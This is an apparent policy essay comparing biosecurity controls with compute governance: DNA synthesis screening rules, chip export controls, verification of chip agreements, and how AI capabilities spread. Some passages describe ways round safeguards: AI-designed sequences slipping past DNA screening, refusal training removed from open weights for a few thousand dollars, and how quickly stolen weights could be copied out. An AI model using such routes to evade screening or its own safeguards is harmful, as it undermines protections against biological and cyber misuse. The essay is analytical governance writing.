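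In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's laboratory in New York State announced that it had made poliovirus from a published genetic sequence and DNA bought by mail order. Some commentators concluded that a terrorist could now do the same. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, interviewed the scientists and found that they had relied on techniques their laboratory had refined over many years. Newcomers learned the hardest technique from colleagues at the bench, and even trained virologists struggled to reproduce it from the written method.

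Aum fits this account only in part. Its use of a vaccine strain was a mistake in choosing materials and had little to do with manual skill. The group was also badly run, and its leader kept changing the plans. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reasonably counts poor management as part of the barrier, but that part of the barrier will not stop a well-run group.

A lack of skill does not stop insiders, who already have the training. According to the FBI, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, who had worked with anthrax for about two decades at an army laboratory. He died before any trial, and an expert panel of the US National Academies later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one person with training and access carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum's whole organisation had failed to do.

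### Kits, contract laboratories and robots

Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument point out that companies keep developing products and services that replace laboratory skill. In the 1970s, biologists often had to purify their own enzymes for cutting and joining DNA, while students today use a kit with a page of instructions. Contract laboratories will carry out a whole procedure for a customer with no laboratory experience.

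Robots may take over more of the manual laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes three experiments in which a commercial robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts from an OpenAI model. In another project, language models controlling a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

In 2016 David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a probably extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. A World Health Organization committee remarked that the work had not taken exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans had studied that family of viruses for decades, so the committee may have underrated how much his team already knew.

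ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a leaflet from a group lobbying for stricter rules, estimates that about 100,000 people could engineer a pandemic virus. Such people are very hard to count, but even if the estimate is right, only about one person in 80,000 has this ability. Most of those who do presumably trained for years in institutions where colleagues could see what they were doing.

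The barrier is falling, as the critics say, but unevenly. Kits help most with routine steps that many customers want to perform, and less with an unusual project, where little works the first time and someone has to find out why. Hiring a contract laboratory avoids that difficulty but brings in an outsider who can ask what the work is for.

### The companies that make DNA to order

Such questions matter most in DNA synthesis. A customer uploads a sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company. The company builds the DNA chemically, one letter at a time, joins short pieces into longer ones, and ships the DNA to the customer. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

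A careful DNA supplier checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go ahead. When one does match, a specialist has to judge whether it is a false alarm, since dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. If it is not a false alarm, the supplier checks whether the customer belongs to a real institution and has a good reason to want the material.

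The US government's guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that customers check the recipient and keep a record when they pass such DNA on. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has its own rules for screening sequences and customers, according to *Sequence Screening*, a web page from Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, a member company.

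A 2025 study in Science found that AI-designed sequences could pass the screening tools then in use, and the tools' developers patched them.

Among biology's inputs, made-to-order DNA comes closest to a chokepoint, but it is controlled much more loosely than fissile material. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the first target were met, almost a fifth of suppliers could still be selling DNA without full screening, a gap that would be unacceptable for uranium enrichment.

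DNA synthesis is also less essential to a biological project than fissile material is to a bomb. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without having it made from scratch (reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). She also worries about benchtop synthesisers, which are already in use and make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

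### What the law requires in late 2026

The US government began with voluntary guidance and in 2024 issued a framework for federally funded buyers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers could choose their own screening software under this framework, and they largely vouched for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027.

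Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI, a certified supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers as well as software. The software will send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so suppliers cannot ignore them unnoticed. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

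Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told Science that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to 王. He also warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

Like the July policy on risky experiments, the November policy applies only where there is federal funding, so a supplier that sells only to privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that suppliers will end up screening everyone. Many may, since one system for all orders is simpler than two. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may also adopt the American requirements to keep access to American customers. Neither effect would reach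 suppliers willing to forgo federally funded business, and a malicious customer would look for one of them.

Congress could close this gap. On 29 January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act with support from Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls this a "stopgap" while the government works on a more comprehensive approach to biosecurity.

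The bill has unusually broad support. Major American suppliers want a law that covers the whole market because careful suppliers now compete with firms that skip the checks. The bill was still pending in November, as was a House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

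The European Union is at an earlier stage. Its member states have differing rules on screening or none at all. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) would introduce common duties to screen and report "biotechnology products of concern", including the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens. As an EU regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. Health ministers held only a first debate on it on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In late November the European Parliament voted on companion rules on genetically modified micro-organisms, but European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) mentions no vote on the regulation itself.

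### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Screening matters more if AI can teach what protocols leave out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

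The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further before they failed, and led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

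The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

Nine successes are too few to rule out a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error. We can also learn little from the trial about a group like Aum, which had years to work and a trained virologist who could have judged an AI's advice.

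The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and much of the evidence since then comes from tasks on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks that involved no laboratory work. They also cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, in which the best model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering in their own specialities. Experienced colleagues pass on a lot of knowledge about why experiments go wrong, so this result bears more directly on tacit knowledge than a test of textbook facts would.

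Some researchers think the barrier was never as high as Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believe. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that argues this and shows that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus, the subject of the experiment Vogel studied. However, Hong and colleagues measured success at the bench, which accurate guidance does not guarantee. Chan and colleagues themselves judged in September 2026 that AI mainly helps with digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier.

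AI developers must make judgements before such evidence is complete. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing weapons, perhaps only because it could not rule out serious help from the model. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

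### Software without hands or suppliers

The record of biotechnology is therefore less encouraging for AI than the small number of biological attacks suggests. Attacks have been very rare under rules that bind only grant recipients and a treaty without inspectors, but this is partly because attackers needed years of practice and, more recently, because suppliers could refuse to sell to them. Nobody knows how much these barriers helped, because few groups have attempted an attack and most people capable of one don't want to carry one out.

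Software can spread without either obstacle. Once a skilled programmer has written a tool for breaking into computers, people who could never have written it can run it. An AI model can also adapt the tool or correct the user's mistakes, much as a colleague might help a novice in a laboratory. An AI company can check customers and refuse requests, much as a DNA supplier does, but only while it keeps the model's weights private.

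AI advice on biology is a partial exception, because whoever receives it must still obtain materials and make an experiment work. That helps explain why AI companies care about DNA suppliers. HEAL Security republished an open letter asking American lawmakers to make screening by these suppliers mandatory, and said its supporters ranged from the chief executives of the major AI laboratories to AI sceptics. The request is sensible, but it places the check on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies. It would not help against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory or DNA.

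## Computing power as a counterpart to fissile material

AI software can be developed without a laboratory, but training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for controlling AI through those chips. They compare the inputs to an AI model and find computing power the easiest to govern, for four reasons. Outsiders can detect it, because the largest clusters of chips fill industrial buildings and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Whoever holds a chip can cut off other people's access to it. Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed. Finally, very few companies supply the chips.

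Algorithms lack most of these properties. Any number of people can use the same published method at once, which isn't possible with the same processing power. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Compute is only worth controlling if it largely determines what a model can do. The best evidence that it does is how much of it developers have bought. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, mostly because companies bought more chips. They did so because performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows. However, some specialised models perform impressively with little compute, and a few of those could be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues would still leave small-scale computing unregulated, because regulating it would intrude on millions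 of harmless users.

### From lithography machine to data centre

The supply chain starts with machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government licensed a sale there in 2018 but, as Reuters reported in 2020, did not renew it after American pressure.

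The next step is fabrication. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. In mid-2025 TSMC had about 70 percent of the contract market for all chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025.

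Nvidia designs most AI chips but makes none of them. It had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in 2023, and it reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Its share of AI computing as a whole is smaller, because Google and Amazon now design chips for their own data centres. TSMC makes those chips as well as Nvidia's, so this competition weakens Nvidia's position more than it weakens the manufacturing chokepoint.

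Most of the chips end up in large data centres. Outside China, three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) own much of the computing capacity and rent it out. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, though there are certainly more now.

Production of AI chips is more concentrated than production of nuclear dual-use goods. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of advanced chips if they agreed to.

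### Limits of the comparison with uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare uranium mining and enrichment to chip fabrication and model training. Both processes are slow and expensive, can be monitored, and yield products with both safe and harmful uses. They admit that the match is inexact, because a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to the uranium inside it. Since chips can be reused, limiting their number restricts how fast a country can train models but not how many it can eventually train.

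Chips also emit no radiation, so a port detector that can pick up some nuclear material inside a container can't distinguish a crate of AI chips from other electronics. Inspectors can use radiation to identify uranium and plutonium and to measure the uranium's enrichment, but no instrument can determine from outside what a chip has computed.

Sastry and colleagues consider the release of model weights another significant limit. Bomb designs have leaked without causing much proliferation, because the reader still needs fissile material. Published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip training, the step that needs the most chips. Sastry and colleagues also expect better hardware and algorithms to bring any given capability within reach of smaller developers over time. Compute controls may therefore determine when a capability spreads and to whom, but they may not stop it from spreading.

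### How visible a large training run is

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. They do about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

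Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at standard precision. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a fair assumption. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the chips would use about 38 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking.

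Judged by power use, a training run is much easier to detect than an enrichment plant. A modern centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs about 100 kilowatts, several hundred times less than a 38-megawatt data centre used for training, and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western intelligence agencies exposed in 2009. But finding a secret enrichment plant is enough to establish a violation, whereas a data centre of that size is an ordinary commercial building. Most large data centres don't mainly do AI work, and a satellite can't show whether one is training a model or answering customers' questions, so the owner would have to report what the machines are doing.

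Newer chips are faster, so the same run needs fewer of them. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which went into wide use in 2025, is a little over twice as fast at the same precision, which would cut the 30,000 chips to about 13,000. The company's current platform, Vera Rubin, is faster still. Developers have used the extra speed to train larger models rather than to shrink their data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size would occupy about 67,000 Blackwell chips for 96 days and draw more than 100 megawatts. Leading developers now rarely publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from chip purchases and electricity use.

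All of this assumes the chips are in one place. If developers learn to train efficiently across many smaller sites, each site will be harder to notice.

### Thresholds in law

Two laws now use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A developer may argue that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing it. At the H100 speed assumed above, 3,000 chips would take about 96 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.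 By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

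Neither law requires permission to train a model or inspections to count chips. The thresholds resemble the IAEA's significant quantity only in giving officials a number to apply. A FLOP threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. The AI Act already lets the Commission change its threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament. A lower threshold would cover more small developers, however, and many of their models would be no more dangerous than those already in wide use.

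### US export controls since 2022

The strongest existing controls on compute are American export rules, which aim to keep China behind rather than to make AI safe everywhere. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections but almost the same computing speed. In October 2023 the department rewrote the rule to cover these versions, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

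The 2023 rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so a chipmaker gains nothing by quoting the speed for shorter numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, extended them to high-bandwidth memory, which China could not yet make in quantity.

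In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule also put export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

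American policy on direct sales then loosened. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it went further and agreed to consider licences for the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes chips with a TPP below 21,000 eligible, so Blackwell chips, at around 36,000, remain barred. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half its sales in the United States.

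The volume cap is generous, although the conditions sound strict. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026. At about $30,000 each, that is some 80,000 chips, enough for two or three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the halt casts doubt on the licensing deal that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. The nuclear suppliers also exempted India for diplomatic reasons in 2008, but US policy on chips has changed direction several times in two years.

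### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

Some chips have reached China without a licence. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and other AI technology to China, according to a June report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $400,000, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips. These are charges, not convictions, and the total may include other equipment. But if even half the alleged amount was diverted, the chips would nearly suffice for the 96-day run in the example. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

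Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which was simpler. A customer can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. Uranium has no equivalent, because it cannot be enriched over the internet. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports guidance issued in May confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced chips. Renting from an independent data centre was a separate matter, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes growing concern about such arrangements in Southeast Asia.

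A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it treats remote access more like physical shipments. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

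Twelve million TPP equals only about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit is therefore low enough to catch any serious training project at a single site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers, but coordinating a training run across them would be slow. The greater weakness is that the rule depends on what the exporter "knows", so a buyer can evade it by deceiving an honest exporter with a front company. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

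China has been building its own supply. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced fairly advanced chips since 2023 without EUV machines, by exposing each layer several times with older equipment. This costs more and ruins more chips. A senior Commerce Department official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made working chips with it. The controls appear to have left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought. But 200,000 chips, even somewhat slower ones, are enough for several training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the controls limit the scale of Chinese AI more than they prevent China from training any particular model.

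### How inspectors could check a chip agreement

Export controls try to keep chips away from a rival, whereas an agreement with that rival would have to show each side what the other's chips are doing. The first step would be a register of advanced chips. Each chip would have a serial number, and its maker, each later owner and the data centre would report where it went. TSMC's output would give inspectors a fairly reliable starting total if TSMC made all the relevant chips.

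Chips are easier to audit than plutonium in solution because an inspector can count them exactly. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 30,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Material accounting at a large reprocessing plant could detect a loss with that level of confidence only after enough material for dozens of bombs had gone missing. The calculation works only if inspectors can visit at short notice, before anyone moves chips between sites, and it does not help find chips that were never registered. China's own factories would be the obvious source of unregistered chips.

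Remote location checks could reduce the travel needed for inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip responds with a coded signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip sold to a German company is not in China, but it is less useful for chips sold to a data centre in a neighbouring country, close to the Chinese border. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled, or it may be broken.

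The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, would require such checks for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Both sides have money at stake, and Sputnik noted that three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location technology.

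The bill would accept either location signals or on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to put the chips back. Nuclear inspectors learned to ask for access at 24 hours' notice or less.

Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they compute. Power meters would help a little, since a training run tends to draw heavy, steady power for weeks, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls with the time of day. For more detail, inspectors would need records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, a short code that reveals nothing about the weights, while the developer keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from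 a random sample of chips, ask the developer which declared run each belongs to, and repeat a short stretch of that run to check that it produces the same weights. Nobody has yet used this method at the scale of a leading model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and want chips that enforce the rules themselves, for example by not running beyond a set amount of computation or without a current licence. They acknowledge that these hardware changes are not ready. A government that depended on such chips would also worry about who could switch them off.

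### Baker's case for optimism

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that verifying compliance with AI rules could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. It considers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips. Baker expects governments to fear spying, but points out that almost all of them have told inspectors where their nuclear power facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Inspections will cost money and interrupt work, but by his rough calculation no more than nuclear inspections do. He acknowledges that there is no legal precedent, but argues that governments could begin with an incomplete scheme and expand it, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

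Baker's conclusion holds only if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and if governments set up a basic system before a crisis makes them want a better one. He finds that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures of detection, though successful cheating would not appear in the record.

His point about disclosing locations is also less convincing since the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites in June 2025. A government that regards its data centres as vital to its security will now be more reluctant to tell a rival where they are. Satellites can already find the largest ones, so a list would reveal less about them than about smaller or better-hidden sites.

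### What Panda and Daley warn about

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon agree that governments should prepare the technical work early. Both come from nuclear policy, and they complain that people in AI confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays civilian. Arms control treaties let countries check whether their rivals are keeping to agreed limits, and each treaty has its own procedures. A US–Chinese deal on training runs would belong with the arms control treaties. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were historically political, and they expect the same for AI.

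Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, shows how politics can limit even a technical question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and how much spying it feared, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

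Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body check the records. He expects the difficulties to interact, so that "an improvement in one can worsen another". More detailed records give more assurance but reveal more about how a rival builds its models. If the two sides limit the records to protect those secrets, doubts will remain, and opponents at home will use them to demand more access. Better AI analysis would make cheating easier to spot, but it would also let each side infer more secrets from the same data.

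Baker also assumes that both countries want the warning such a deal would provide. A country that expects a short lead in AI to become a lasting advantage has little reason to announce its next training run. This is a harder problem for his plan than the cost of inspections, and better chips cannot solve it. The technical work is still useful, because a government that did want an agreement would otherwise have to wait years for the tools.

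### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate prompted an early objection from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in trace amounts, while AI is "essentially software-based and general-purpose" and increasingly open-source. They also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and thought this fear was distracting governments from harms to minorities and poorer countries. They preferred a regulator that approves products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change.

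Their objection is convincing for models already in circulation, which no inspector could count, but weaker for training. Afina and Lewis mention that training can require supercomputers but don't consider whether governments could monitor those machines. Sastry and colleagues base their whole argument on that possibility. Product approval would also come too late if a company's internal use of a model were dangerous, or if someone stole the weights before release.

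A more serious difficulty is that the agency would have to concentrate its inspections on the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Both are recognised nuclear powers that open only selected facilities to the IAEA, so neither has ever allowed the IAEA to inspect it in the way an AI agency would need to.

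## How AI capabilities spread after they are created

Inspectors who checked every large data centre in the United States and China would learn where developers train new models, but much less about where the models and the knowledge behind them go next. A model is a file, and the knowledge of how to build one is in papers and in people's heads. Both can spread by several routes, which differ in what the recipient gets, what it costs them and whether anyone can reverse the spread.

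### Papers and people

In 2017 researchers at Google published a paper describing the transformer, a neural network design that nearly every leading language model has since used in some version. A published idea can't be withdrawn, and competitors get it for free, but they still have to pay for the skilled staff and compute to apply it.

The leading American companies now publish much less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training compute secret. Secrecy slows competitors, but knowing that something is possible helps them. In September 2024 OpenAI launched o1, which reasons at length before it answers, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with a paper describing its method. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

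Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. A new employer gets this knowledge by paying them a salary, sometimes a very high one. Even if a court orders an engineer to return documents, the engineer still remembers the work. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

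Capabilities can also spread through stolen documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese firms. As with A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, anyone who received the files would still have had to build the machines.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive costing a few hundred dollars. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the copying takes

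2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds

or about four and a half hours. Training the same model might have occupied 30,000 chips for three months. The hard part is getting in, and companies can also make it hard to get the file out. Anthropic has since 2025 limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were ten megabits per second, the copying would take 18 days, and security staff would have a fair chance of noticing.

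Someone who steals an AI model's weights by copying the file leaves the original in place, so no inventory could reveal the theft. Nuclear accounting can look for missing material, because a theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner 8 kg short, even if measurement errors hide the gap. The best-known leak of model weights happened in March 2023, when a user of an internet forum posted those of LLaMA, which Meta had been giving only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but others stayed in circulation.

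### Weights released on purpose

Developers of open-weight models give the weights away. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists several good reasons to do so. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

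The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. A company that keeps its weights private can block a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 under a US government order. A developer loses these options once it publishes the weights. A download site may delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but everyone who already has the file keeps it.

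Safeguards inside the model don't last either. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, so a user who has the weights can train the refusals away. The Republican chairmen of two US House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

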